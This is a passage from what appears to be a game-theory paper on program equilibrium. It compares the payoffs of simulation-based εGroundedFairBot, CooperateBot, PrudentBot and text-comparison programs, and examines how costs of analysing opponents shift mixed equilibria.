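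The argument only partly applies to simulation-based programs, because they have trouble telling CooperateBot from εGroundedFairBot. At ε = 0.1, the earlier version of εGroundedFairBot that first tests its opponent twice against DefectBot earns 3.9 against CooperateBot but only 2.92 against εGroundedFairBot, which sometimes fails the test by cooperating blindly. This version is worth using only if at least about 8% of opponents are CooperateBots. A mixed equilibrium of the same kind still exists among the corresponding four programs when the cost of simulation is low, but about 8% of its programs are CooperateBots even if that cost is close to zero. At ε = 0.01, the share falls to about 1%, but runs are much longer.

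Both mixtures also depend on which other programs are available. A player who knows the texts of the programs in the mixture could submit one that cooperates only with opponents whose texts are on a list. If the list leaves out CooperateBot, this program earns 4 against CooperateBot and 3 against the others. In the proof-based example, PrudentBot earns the same before costs, so the mixture is no longer an equilibrium if comparing texts costs less than $2k$. Charging for the analysis of opponents can therefore favour the kind of text comparison that simulation was meant to replace.
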